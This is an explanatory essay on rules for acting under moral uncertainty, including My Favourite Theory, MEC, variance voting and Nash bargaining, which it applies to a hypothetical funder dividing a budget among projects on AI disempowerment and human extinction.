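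The test can miss fanaticism when several views have enormous stakes for similar reasons. If the funder divided the high-stakes version into two variants with half a point of credence each, removing only one of them would still leave Improve first. The funder should therefore remove all the views that share a source of high stakes, such as the assumption that people will settle billions of galaxies, at the same time. If the winner then changes, the funder should recheck the reasons for that assumption and for the credence in it, and show both rankings to whoever approves the grant.

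## Acting only on the most probable definition

A version of the potential definition with 1% credence was enough to drop Restrict from first place to below doing nothing, but it would have made no difference under My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, the funder considers only the view they find most probable and picks the best option according to it. The funder has a credence of 0.40 in the potential definition, 0.35 in the disempowerment definition and 0.25 in the extinction definition. Improve scores highest under the potential definition, so the funder picks Improve.

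The philosopher Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996. Gustafsson points out that many people already follow a similar rule when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory says. Someone who says their goal is preventing extinction and ranks every project by it does the same, even if they would admit to some doubt about that goal.

My Favourite Theory needs no common scale, because the funder never adds scores from different definitions. It doesn't need cardinal scores either, since the order of the options under the most probable definition is enough. Doubling every extinction score, adding Race to the list or removing Restrict from it doesn't change the result. Claims about enormous stakes don't affect the result either, unless they come from the most probable definition.

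Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman also argued, in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), that the rule protects people from value pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off. Someone who follows a single theory with a consistent ranking cannot trade in a circle. If the theory's own ranking is circular, they can still lose out, but then the fault lies with the theory.

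### Ties

The simple rule needs some changes. MacAskill and Ord imagine John, who splits his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman's version prevents this by forbidding him to follow whichever of two equally credible theories he has violated more recently.

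The simple rule also handles ties badly. Suppose the funder considers the disempowerment definition most probable and Restrict is unavailable. None, Spare and Improve all score 0 under that definition, so the rule permits doing nothing, although Spare is better than nothing under both of the other definitions. Gustafsson and Torpman break such ties using the second most credible theory, then the third, and so on. MacAskill and Ord accept that these repairs work, though the repairs make the rule less elegant.

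Near-ties in credence are harder to fix. If the funder moved just 3 percentage points of credence from the potential definition to the disempowerment definition, the choice would switch from Improve to Restrict, which ranks below doing nothing under the potential definition. Small changes in credence can also switch the winner under MEC, but only when the leading totals are close.

### Ignoring the stakes

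Suppose the funder can run Improve in two ways. Citizens' panels could make the collective choices with advice from AI systems, or the AI systems could make some of those choices themselves. The first way scores 4.4 under the potential definition and 0 under the disempowerment definition. The second scores 4.5 and −10 respectively. Both score 0 under the extinction definition. My Favourite Theory recommends the second way because it scores 0.1 points higher under the potential definition, even though it scores 10 points lower under the disempowerment definition, a loss as large as the gain from Restrict would have been.

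Weighted by credence, the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 3.5. MEC would give the same result as My Favourite Theory only if one point of potential were worth more than 87.5 points of disempowerment.

MacAskill and Ord describe a similar case, in which you could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. You have 51% credence that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, which would make acting slightly better than not acting. But you have 49% credence that doing harm is much worse, which would make acting gravely wrong. They think acting would be reckless.

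Gustafsson replies that "more at stake" compares value across theories, so the objection fails if nobody can justify such comparisons. That is true, but defending the rule in a case like the funder's requires thorough scepticism about comparisons. Someone who is unsure whether a potential point is worth half a disempowerment point or ten of them still knows enough to prefer the citizens' panels.

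Scepticism helps even less when one option is nearly the best on every view. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group, a person has 0.51 credence in one theory and 0.49 in another, and has three options.

| Option | First theory (0.51) | Second theory (0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

My Favourite Theory recommends A. It can never recommend B, because B is not the best option on either theory. Yet B is 95% of the way from the worst option to the best on each theory, which we can see without comparing the two theories. B also has the highest total unless a unit on one theory is worth about 18 or more units on the other. The doctor who shared the drug between Anne and Charlotte made a choice like B.

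MacAskill and colleagues add that the analogy with factual uncertainty doesn't support My Favourite Theory. The most probable outcome of a car journey is that nobody crashes, but we don't decide whether to wear a seat belt by assuming that nobody will crash.

### How many definitions are there?

Suppose the funder notices that their 0.40 credence in the potential definition is split between two versions of it, with 0.20 in each. The first values a world of AI successors at 0.6 of the value of the flourishing future, as before, and the second at 0.5. Only Restrict's score differs between the versions, and only slightly: it is −4.4 on the first and −4.3 on the second. But the disempowerment definition, at 0.35, is now the most probable, so My Favourite Theory recommends Restrict.

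The funder has described one of their own views more carefully without learning anything about the projects, and as a result they fund a project that is worse than doing nothing on both versions of that view. Under MEC, the same change in description would raise Restrict's total by 0.02.

To use My Favourite Theory, we need a way to tell whether two views are different theories or versions of the same one. MacAskill and Ord call this the problem of theory-individuation. Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they give different prescriptions.

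The funder can apply this test to the two versions by comparing two hypothetical grants. The first would shift 10 percentage points of probability from the empty world to a world of valuable AI successors, and the second would shift 5.5 points from the empty world to a flourishing human future. The first grant scores 6 on one version and 5 on the other, while the second scores 5.5 on both, so the versions rank the grants differently. Unless the funder is certain never to face such a choice, the versions count as separate theories, and Restrict wins.

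The funder could be unsure about any number in the potential column, so there could be many more than two versions. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Tracy has to choose between a larger total benefit that goes mostly to a few people and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, which favours the more equal distribution. She isn't sure how much extra weight prioritarianism should give to people who are worse off, so her credence in it is spread over 98 versions at 1% each, which would disagree in a few rare cases. On Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, utilitarianism is her favourite theory because no single version of prioritarianism has more than 1%, so she should choose the larger total even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

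Gustafsson replies that if the objection is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on a different rule, My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If the objection is instead that the 98 versions clearly belong together, then there must be a better way to individuate theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. A weaker objection, that a view with tiny credence should not determine the choice, has the same problems as My Favourite Option, even if they arise less often, just as requiring a two-thirds majority makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them.

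MacAskill and colleagues deny that they rely on the principle that a conscientious person never does what is almost certainly wrong. They could hardly rely on it, since maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) sometimes recommends such acts when the stakes are high enough. They argue that nothing else supports Tracy's choice, because if we cannot compare the theories, we cannot say that more is at stake according to utilitarianism.

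Gustafsson's second answer would be stronger if somebody had a better way of deciding which views count as the same theory. Ninety-eight kinds of prioritarianism obviously belong together, but the funder's case is less clear. Suppose one person thinks machine successors could be worth nearly as much as we are, and another thinks they would be worth nothing. It is not obvious whether the two hold the same definition, because they disagree about some of the largest decisions the funder could face.

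Fine individuation also favours simple views. A view that scores only whether humans are alive has fewer disputable numbers than one that measures the quality of the whole future, so it splits into fewer versions and its credence is less divided. Gustafsson suggests that this bias may be justified, because arbitrary details count against a theory. But if they do, the funder should already have lowered their credence in the theory, and My Favourite Theory would penalize it a second time.

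Christian Tarsney has proposed a coarser version of the rule. It groups theories whose values we can compare, applies MEC within each group, and follows the group with the most credence. If the extinction and potential definitions share a unit, they form a group with a credence of 0.65, and the funder chooses Spare, because its average calculated earlier was 3.05, compared with 2.77 for Improve. Splitting the potential definition would not change this, because both versions would stay in the group. The funder would therefore choose a different intervention under each of the three ways of counting.

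| How the funder counts | View or group with the most credence | Project chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate definitions | Potential (0.40) | Improve |
| Potential definition split in two | Disempowerment (0.35) | Restrict |
| Extinction and potential definitions combined | The combined group (0.65) | Spare |

MacAskill and colleagues object that Tarsney's version does not help Tracy if her 99 theories are all incomparable. Each theory then forms its own group, and utilitarianism is still the most probable at 2%.

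### Choosing the option most likely to be right

Under My Favourite Option, the funder chooses the option most likely to be the best available. Improve is best with probability 0.40, Restrict with 0.35 and Spare with 0.25, so the funder picks Improve. Splitting the potential definition into two versions doesn't change this, because Improve is best on both and their credences add up to the same total. The rule also gives the answer that seems right in Tracy's case.

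The rule still selects Improve after the split only because both versions rank it first. If each version favoured a slightly different design of Improve, each design would have a 0.20 probability of being best. The rule would then select Restrict, which has a probability of 0.35, even though each design beats Restrict under both versions of the potential definition. Plurality elections have the same weakness when two similar candidates split the vote.

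Like My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option ignores stakes. It recommends A in the Happier Lives Institute's example and the AI-run form of Improve in the funder's example. Under both rules, the funder would put the whole budget into one project, however evenly its credence is divided.

MacAskill and Ord show that it can also lead someone through a value pump. In their example, Ursula has almost equal credence in three theories, which rank four options as follows.

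| Theory | Credence | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A and swaps it for B because B is better on theories 2 and 3. She then swaps B for C, which is better on theories 1 and 2, and C for A′, which is better on theories 1 and 3. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories. The funder's projects also form a cycle when compared in pairs, as they did when we rescaled the scores for each pair, so the funder could lose out in the same way.

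A common reply is that Ursula should look ahead. If she knows she will trade C for A′, accepting C means ending up with A′, which is worse than B on two of the three theories, so she should stop at B. MacAskill and Ord note that this reply works in simple cases but fails in more complicated ones constructed by Włodek Rabinowicz.

In their later book, MacAskill and colleagues argue against My Favourite Option because it ignores stakes. They don't use the value-pump argument, which makes sense because the form of variance voting they defend there can also produce cycles.

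### A plan that is worse on every view

Gustafsson later turned against My Favourite Theory, the rule he had defended with Torpman. He found a kind of sequence in which the rule does badly by the standards of every theory involved, despite its protection from value pumps, which had seemed a clear advantage.

You have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. You know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but you don't know which. The argument will raise your credence in the theory it supports by ε, which is less than 1/4. We will use ε = 0.1, so that credence will rise to 0.6. You will then choose between going up and going down, and the value of each option will depend on what you have learned.

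| Choice | Argument supports T1: value on T1 | Argument supports T1: value on T2 | Argument supports T2: value on T1 | Argument supports T2: value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the argument supports, T1 or T2, is your favourite theory, and going up is worth 5 on that theory instead of 4. Anyone who follows My Favourite Theory will therefore go up.

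Before you read the paper, the probability that T1 is true and the argument supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. T1 has a probability of 0.5, so the probability that the argument supports T1 if T1 is true is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. According to T1, always going up is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The values for T2 mirror those for T1, so the two plans are also worth 3.4 and 4 according to T2.

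For a general ε, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε on each theory, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4. Each theory gains 1 point when it is the favourite and loses 3 when it isn't. Because the favourite is only slightly more likely to be true, the losses outweigh the gains.

You could know in advance that another available plan has a higher expected value than the one you will follow, whichever theory is true. Gustafsson thinks an adequate rule should never lead to this. His principle is that we should not follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory in which we have some credence. Scepticism about comparing value across theories doesn't undermine this argument, because it only requires comparing 3.4 with 4 within T1 and, separately, within T2.

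Someone might object that the calculation should use 0.5 rather than 0.6, because you currently think the argument is equally likely to support either theory. Gustafsson replies that using 0.5 would make the principle count against MEC even when the theories are perfectly comparable. Suppose that, after your credence in the supported theory rises to 3/4, going up is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, while going down is worth 2 and 6. MEC recommends going up, which has an expected value of 4, against 3 for going down. With 0.5, going up would be worth 3 on each theory and going down 4, so the principle would count against MEC. With the conditional probability of 3/4, going up is worth 4 and going down 3, which agrees with MEC.

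It may also seem odd that the new argument determines which choice you face, so Gustafsson gives a longer version in which an unrelated random event determines it. In half of the cases, going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2. In the other half, it is worth 1 on T1 and 7 on T2. Going down is always worth 6 on both. You go up only when doing so is worth more on your favourite theory. With ε at 0.1, this plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, whereas going down every time is worth 6.

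### Sticking to a plan

A defender of My Favourite Theory could suggest choosing a plan before you read the paper and sticking to it. Under both T1 and T2, the best plan is to go up only if the argument supports that theory, so you would not adopt the plan of always going up.

Gustafsson has two objections to this. You would have to ignore what you learned from the paper, which doesn't seem conscientious, and your later choices would depend on the credences you had at one privileged moment. A foundation that bound itself to a ten-year strategy would be acting on the definition its board preferred when writing the strategy, even after the board had changed its mind for good reasons.

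Replying to Gustafsson's earlier argument about such sequences, MacAskill and colleagues say that whether people should foresee the choices ahead and pick the best sequence is a separate question. Foresight can help Ursula because her later trades affect the value of her earlier ones, but it does not help here because you make only one choice after reading the paper. Looking ahead would change your behaviour only if you also committed to a plan.

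### Why variance voting has the same problem

Gustafsson's argument also applies to My Favourite Option, the Borda Rule, range normalization and variance normalization, at least when we apply these methods only to the available options. They all recommend going up in both cases.

With two theories, the option that the more credible theory favours is the most likely to be right. Under the Borda Rule, going up scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and going down scores −0.2. Under range or variance normalization, the choice depends only on the credences, as it did when we compared the funder's projects in pairs.

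Without comparisons, we can say little about either choice except that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible. Gustafsson finds it hard to see what a conscientious person could do except follow the more credible theory. But anyone who does so in each choice ends up with the plan that is worse according to both theories.

A fixed exchange rate prevents this, whatever the rate is. Suppose one unit on T1 is worth r units on T2. When the argument supports T1, going up adds 0.6r to the weighted total and subtracts 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so MEC recommends it only if r is above 2. When the argument supports T2, going up adds 0.6 and subtracts 0.4 × 3r = 1.2r, so MEC recommends it only if r is below 0.5. No value of r meets both conditions. Variance voting over the available options recommends going up both times because it changes the rate between the two cases, setting r to 3 in the first,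 where the gap is 1 on T1 and 3 on T2, and to 1/3 in the second, where the gaps are reversed.

Normalizing over a wider set of options would also hold the rate steady, but Gustafsson finds problems with each way of choosing the set. If the set contains every possible option, the Borda scores become infinity minus infinity. Range normalization also fails, because we can always imagine a happier world and so total utilitarianism has no best option. Variance normalization needs a probability for each option to keep the variance finite, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these probabilities from the decision-maker's fundamental prior. Gustafsson doubts that what we should do now could depend on credences we held before we had any evidence. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues never justify this choice.

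We could instead normalize over all the plans available at the start. In the two-theory case, the scores are symmetric, so r = 1 and you go down. But then the right choice after reading the paper would depend partly on what you could have chosen if the argument had supported the other theory. Gustafsson thinks options you can no longer reach should not matter.

### Choosing between the methods

MEC satisfies Gustafsson's principle as long as the exchange rates stay fixed. If one plan has a higher expected value than another on every theory, it also has a higher weighted total, whatever positive rates we use. Gustafsson concludes that MEC might be our best approach even if the rates are to some extent arbitrary.

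He thinks the exchange rates between moral theories are arbitrary. In his view, even a universal scale of value would not help, because the usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favour a version with large stakes over one with small stakes. Our credences in those versions would then be as arbitrary as the exchange rates. The only alternative he mentions is that it may be irrational to have credence in more than one moral theory, but that would not help someone who does not already know which theory to be certain of.

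Makins proposes scoring options by how much we would want them if a view were true, which could supply one set of rates, at least for a single person whose desires stay fairly stable. However, Côté (2023) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, given minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. He also argues that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results, so his argument is no reason to go back to My Favourite Theory.

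Gustafsson's argument gives the funder a new reason to calculate the standard deviations once, from a reference list, and keep using them. The earlier reason was that recalculating them for each round of grants allows cycles and manipulation. The new reason is that it also allows a series of grants that is worse in expectation under every definition, even if nobody manipulates anything. If the funder later comes to think that losing control is worse than they had assumed, they can move credence to a version of the disempowerment definition with larger stakes, without changing the exchange rates.

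The argument does not determine which rates the funder should fix. Counting a point equally under every definition ranks Restrict first, while using the standard deviations from the original list favours Spare. Either scale passes Gustafsson's test if the funder keeps to it. My Favourite Theory remains defensible for someone who makes a single choice between two options and does not know how to compare the views that disagree about it. That defence does not apply to a foundation that makes grants every year and expects its credences to change as it learns.

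## Dividing the budget by bargaining between the definitions

A funder who follows MEC or My Favourite Theory will usually put the whole budget into one project. Suppose each project's effects are proportional to its funding, and Spare, Restrict and Improve receive shares s, r and i of the budget. On the shared-anchor scale, the total expected choiceworthiness is then 1.98s + 2.74r + 1.80i. Every dollar moved to Restrict raises that total, so Restrict gets everything. Under variance voting, Spare gets everything. A funder who follows MEC would split the budget only if the leading projects tie or if a project's returns diminish as it grows.

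Many donors who are unsure what matters would rather divide their money. Some philosophers have tried to justify this by allotting each moral view a share of the resources, or of bargaining power, in proportion to the donor's credence in it.

### Splitting in proportion to credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should give each cause a share equal to her credence in the theory that recommends it, a rule they call Proportionality.

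Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), splitting a budget is rarely the best choice. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. Suppose also that, under either theory, 1% of her money does one unit of good at the less effective cause. If she spends d% of her money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, the expected good is 260 + 0.8d units, so under MEC she should spend it all on deworming.

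The main argument for Proportionality is that splitting seems right in Jane's case. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that some large donors already give this way. Open Philanthropy, which made grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, called its approach "worldview diversification" and gave some resources to each of several worldviews. But those worldviews combined moral positions with factual ones, so the practice is weak evidence that moral doubt in particular calls for splitting.

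They also question the analogy with factual uncertainty that supports MEC. A rule for factual uncertainty is meant to identify the best gamble, whereas they think a rule for moral uncertainty should identify the best compromise. This probably won't persuade someone who already accepts the analogy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest that the intuition about splitting may be mistaken, or that the people who have it may be assuming diminishing returns, in which case MEC could recommend splitting too.

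For our funder, a plain split gives Spare 25%, Restrict 35% and Improve 40%. The gain is 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 4 = 2.90 under the extinction definition and 3.50 under the disempowerment definition. Under the potential definition it is only 0.56, because Restrict subtracts 1.54 points, cancelling most of the 1.80 that Improve adds. Jane's charities do not offset each other like this, which is one reason splitting looks so sensible in her case.

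### Letting the definitions trade

Splitting a budget equally can be worthless when the funded projects interfere with each other. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, which favours a contraception programme. If she splits her money equally between the programmes, their effects cancel out. On the paper's illustrative numbers, the split is worth 0 on each theory, while spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on each. Jane should therefore buy nets, even though they are not the best option on either theory.

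Two people with these views could reach that result by making a deal, so perhaps one person who is unsure between the views should do the same. Bostrom (2009) proposed a version of this idea, the Parliamentary Model, which he developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it was a bit under-determined. Newberry and Ord (2021) later set it out more formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

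Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a marketplace to a parliament. Each theory's representative owns a share of the budget equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other, and they sign a contract only if they all expect to do better than by spending separately. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) contains an earlier form of the proposal.

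The two ways of running Improve from the previous section show how a contract could help our funder. The AI-run version scored 4.5 under the potential definition and −10 under the disempowerment definition, while citizens' panels scored 4.4 and 0. Without a contract, the potential definition's representative picks the AI-run version, which makes the plain split worth −0.5 under the disempowerment definition.

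Suppose the disempowerment definition's representative offers to move 3% of the total budget out of Restrict, with 2% going to Spare and 1% to the panels, if the potential definition's representative switches to panels. The gain rises from −0.5 to 3.2 under the disempowerment definition and from 0.56 to 0.72 under the potential definition, and stays at 2.90 under the extinction definition. The representatives can agree to this trade without deciding how many points of potential a point of control is worth.

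### Nash bargaining

There are usually many deals that would leave everyone better off, so a bargaining theory needs a rule for choosing between them. The mathematician John Nash showed in 1950 that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

- Rescaling one bargainer's scores does not change the deal.
- No alternative is better for one bargainer without being worse for another.
- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
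- Removing an option that nobody would have chosen does not change the deal.

The rule picks the deal with the largest product of the bargainers' gains over a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. A deal that gives two bargainers gains of 4 each (a product of 16) therefore beats one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 (a product of 12).

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply a version of this rule in which views with more credence have more bargaining power. They raise each gain to the power of the credence before multiplying, which is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. With None as the fallback, the funder chooses s, r and i to maximize

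0.25 × log(6s + 4r) + 0.35 × log(10r) + 0.40 × log(1.2s − 4.4r + 4.5i)

where the shares add up to 1. The expressions in brackets are the gains under the extinction, disempowerment and potential definitions. The solution is about 18% for Spare, 24% for Restrict and 58% for Improve, with gains of 2.05, 2.35 and 1.80.

Restrict gets much less than the 35% credence in the disempowerment definition because spending on it sharply reduces the gain under the potential definition. Moving 1% of the budget from Restrict to Improve, starting from the plain split, raises that gain of 0.56 by 0.089 points, or 16%. About half of the increase comes from the extra work on Improve and half from the damage Restrict no longer does. The gain falls by 3% under the disempowerment definition and by about 1% under the extinction definition. Because logarithms respond to proportional changes, the sum of logarithms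 rises, and it keeps rising until Restrict is down to 24%. Spare ends below 25% partly because Restrict already supplies nearly half of the gain under the extinction definition.

Multiplying every score under the potential definition by 1,000 adds the same constant to the sum for every possible budget, so the solution stays the same. The high-stakes version of that definition decided the ranking under MEC with 1% credence, but here it would change each project's share by less than one percentage point. Splitting a definition into two identical copies also changes nothing, because the formula adds their credences together.

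### How much depends on the fallback

Bargaining avoids the need for an exchange rate, but the funder has to choose a fallback instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that imaginary representatives of moral theories, unlike real negotiators, have no actual outcome that will follow if talks fail. The fallbacks they list include doing nothing and the "random dictator", which lets each theory decide everything with a probability equal to its credence. A third, "anti-utopia", assigns each theory the lowest score it gives to any option, though there may be no single option that all the theories rank worst. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the plain split as the fallback when the budget is divisible.

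The table shows what the formula recommends for the original projects under each fallback. Shares may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Fallback | Spare | Restrict | Improve | Gains over None (extinction, disempowerment, potential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% | 2.05, 2.35, 1.80 |
| Plain split or random dictator | 25% | 35% | 40% | 2.90, 3.50, 0.56 |
| Anti-utopia | 36% | 46% | 17% | 4.05, 4.65, −0.84 |
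| Anti-utopia, with Race on the list | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0.53, 1.33, 3.32 |

When the plain split is the fallback, bargaining leaves it unchanged, because no other division is better under one definition without being worse under another. When anti-utopia is the fallback, the potential definition's representative accepts a budget that is worse than doing nothing in order to avoid a score of −4.4.

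Although nobody would fund Race, including it as an option again affects the result. It makes the worst case much worse under the extinction and disempowerment definitions, which weakens their representatives' bargaining positions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback without options that are worse than some other option on every theory. As with variance voting, this stops working once the funder gives some credence to a view on which Race is good. Doing nothing is a safer fallback in this respect, since adding bad projects to the list does not change it.

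But if the fallback is doing nothing, every view has a veto. Suppose the funder has 1% credence in a pro-extinctionist view that scores Spare at −6, Restrict at −4 and Improve at 0. Its representative would reject any budget that funds Spare or Restrict, leaving only Improve and None. If the fallback is the plain split, the same representative controls 1% of the money and cannot stop the others from spending theirs.

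A drawback of the plain-split fallback is that it entitles the disempowerment definition's representative to spend 35% of the budget on a project that does damage under the potential definition. Owning money does not ordinarily entitle me to spend it on wrecking your house. Choosing between these fallbacks therefore partly means deciding whether one representative may fund work that is harmful under another's definition without the other's consent. The funder has to decide this, because the bargaining formula does not settle it.

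Using a lottery as the fallback also puts risk-averse theories at a disadvantage. The Happier Lives Institute describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health. On that theory, getting 36% of the money for certain is as good as a 60% chance of getting all of it. The theory's representative therefore gives up a lot to avoid the lottery and ends up with only about half of the money. It is hard to see why risk aversion alone should reduce a theory's funding.

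### Jackson cases

Philosophers often support MEC with Jackson cases, named after Frank Jackson, in which you should choose an option that you know is not the best. In the standard example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and you don't know which. If you block the shaft they are in, you save them all, and if you block the other, they all die. If you do nothing, ten die. You should do nothing, although you know that blocking one of the shafts would be better. The doctor who shared the drug between Anne and Charlotte faced a moral version of this problem.

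A plain split fails in such cases because it gives resources only to options that some theory ranks first. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which ten giraffes are in shaft A and twenty canaries are in shaft B. You give equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which each animal counts the same, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

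| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. When an option can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead hold a lottery in which each theory's representative has a chance of deciding equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, the lottery here is a coin toss, worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to block neither.

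The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which option B scored 9 on both theories and A and C each scored 10 on one and −10 on the other. The lottery is worth 0.2 on one theory and −0.2 on the other, so both representatives prefer B to the lottery. Jackson cases are therefore a good argument against My Favourite Theory but a poor one for choosing MEC over bargaining.

The two methods can still lead to different compromises. Saving a giraffe is worth 1 on both Singer's view and Kagan's, which gives MEC a plausible common unit. With equal credences, blocking B then scores 12.5 and blocking neither scores 12, so MEC recommends blocking B. Anyone who trusts the common unit will think that bargaining leaves out useful information.

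### A single law or treaty

Contracts don't always produce one clear choice. In a trolley case, you have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push George in front of the trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the choice goes to a lottery, with a 10% chance that you kill George. Newberry and Ord object to letting a random process settle what is appropriate. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about randomizing in this case, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

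Their alternative is to have the representatives bargain over an imagined lottery, then choose the option most likely to win it. In the trolley case, that option is to leave George alone.

Suppose our three projects are rival bills, and a legislature can pass only one. The lottery has expected gains of 2.90, 3.50 and 0.56 under the extinction, disempowerment and potential definitions. No single bill matches all three, and no mixture of bills improves on one gain without reducing another, so the representatives cannot agree on a contract. The bill is then chosen by lottery, and Improve is the most likely winner, at 40%. My Favourite Option would also choose Improve, and both methods ignore the stakes. A legislator deciding on a single law or treaty therefore gets little from bargaining unless some available draft is a good compromise under every definition.

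A funder can divide a budget between causes, but the impact on each may not be proportional to the spending. Giving a campaign for a worldwide ban 24% of what it needs might achieve nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume proportional impact because Jane's fortune is small compared with what others already spend on the same causes. The assumption is reasonable for a small funder joining a large campaign, but much less so for one who would have to pay for the entire campaign.

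### Coin flips and separate decisions

Even when a budget divides smoothly, the Nash formula rates an 18/24/58 split and a lottery for the whole budget as equally good. The lottery would give everything to one project, with those percentages as the chances, so each definition's expected gain would be the same as under the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, the formula does not capture what attracts people to splitting.

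Their other main objection is that the result depends on whether we treat decisions separately or together. For example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours spending the money on reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping homeless people.

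If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, with anti-utopia as the fallback, she flips a coin for each. She then has a one in four chance of killing the person and helping the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk. This scores 9 on both theories, because each decision follows the theory that has more at stake in it.

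Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, so she should bargain over them together. A foundation that can approve a three-year budget at one meeting should likewise bargain over the whole budget rather than grant by grant. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan.

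The reply does not help when beliefs change between decisions. In Gustafsson's example, a new paper raises your credence in one of two theories to 0.6 before you choose between going up and going down. Nash bargaining over that choice, with anti-utopia as the fallback, gives going up a 60% chance. Before you read the paper, bargaining this way is worth 3.64 according to each theory, while always going down is worth 4. Bargaining therefore fails the same test as My Favourite Theory, while MEC with fixed exchange rates passes it.

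Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is worse than at least one version of MEC. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call it an open question which is better. The strongest reason for our funder to bargain is that they have no idea how to compare control with survival. A funder with even a rough exchange rate would lose more by bargaining, because bargaining ignores that rate.

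### A tool for trying the methods

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets donors compare these methods. A user fills a parliament with delegates for different worldviews, in proportion to the user's credence in each. Each worldview has weights for considerations such as animals, future people, justice and avoiding risk. The tool uses these weights to score 19 hypothetical projects, then divides a budget among them by MEC, My Favourite Theory, several kinds of voting, Nash bargaining or a "moral marketplace".

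The team tested the tool on nine projects in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. They used a parliament based loosely on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two thirds of whom were utilitarians.

| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Reducing catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread over several causes |
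| Nash bargaining and moral marketplace | Spread most widely |

The test shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal even when the credences and scores stay the same. It is not evidence about which real projects deserve money, because the team invented the projects and found it hard to agree on the numbers.

The results also depended on factual estimates. In a parliament that represented all worldviews equally, the team increased the assumed scale of a project to raise awareness of existential threats by a factor of ten. The project went from doing poorly to being a favourite under both MEC and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting. Multiplying all of a worldview's scores by the same factor doesn't affect the Nash bargaining result, but this change raised one project's scores relative to the others. A funder who uses bargaining because values are hard to compare still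 has to estimate what each project would achieve.

Rethink Priorities has since adapted the tool to other problems, such as dividing money for building a social movement. But it offers that version as a template and does not endorse some of its key settings. In a funding proposal for a version aimed at donor advisers, it acknowledges that some users may not know what credences to give particular worldviews.
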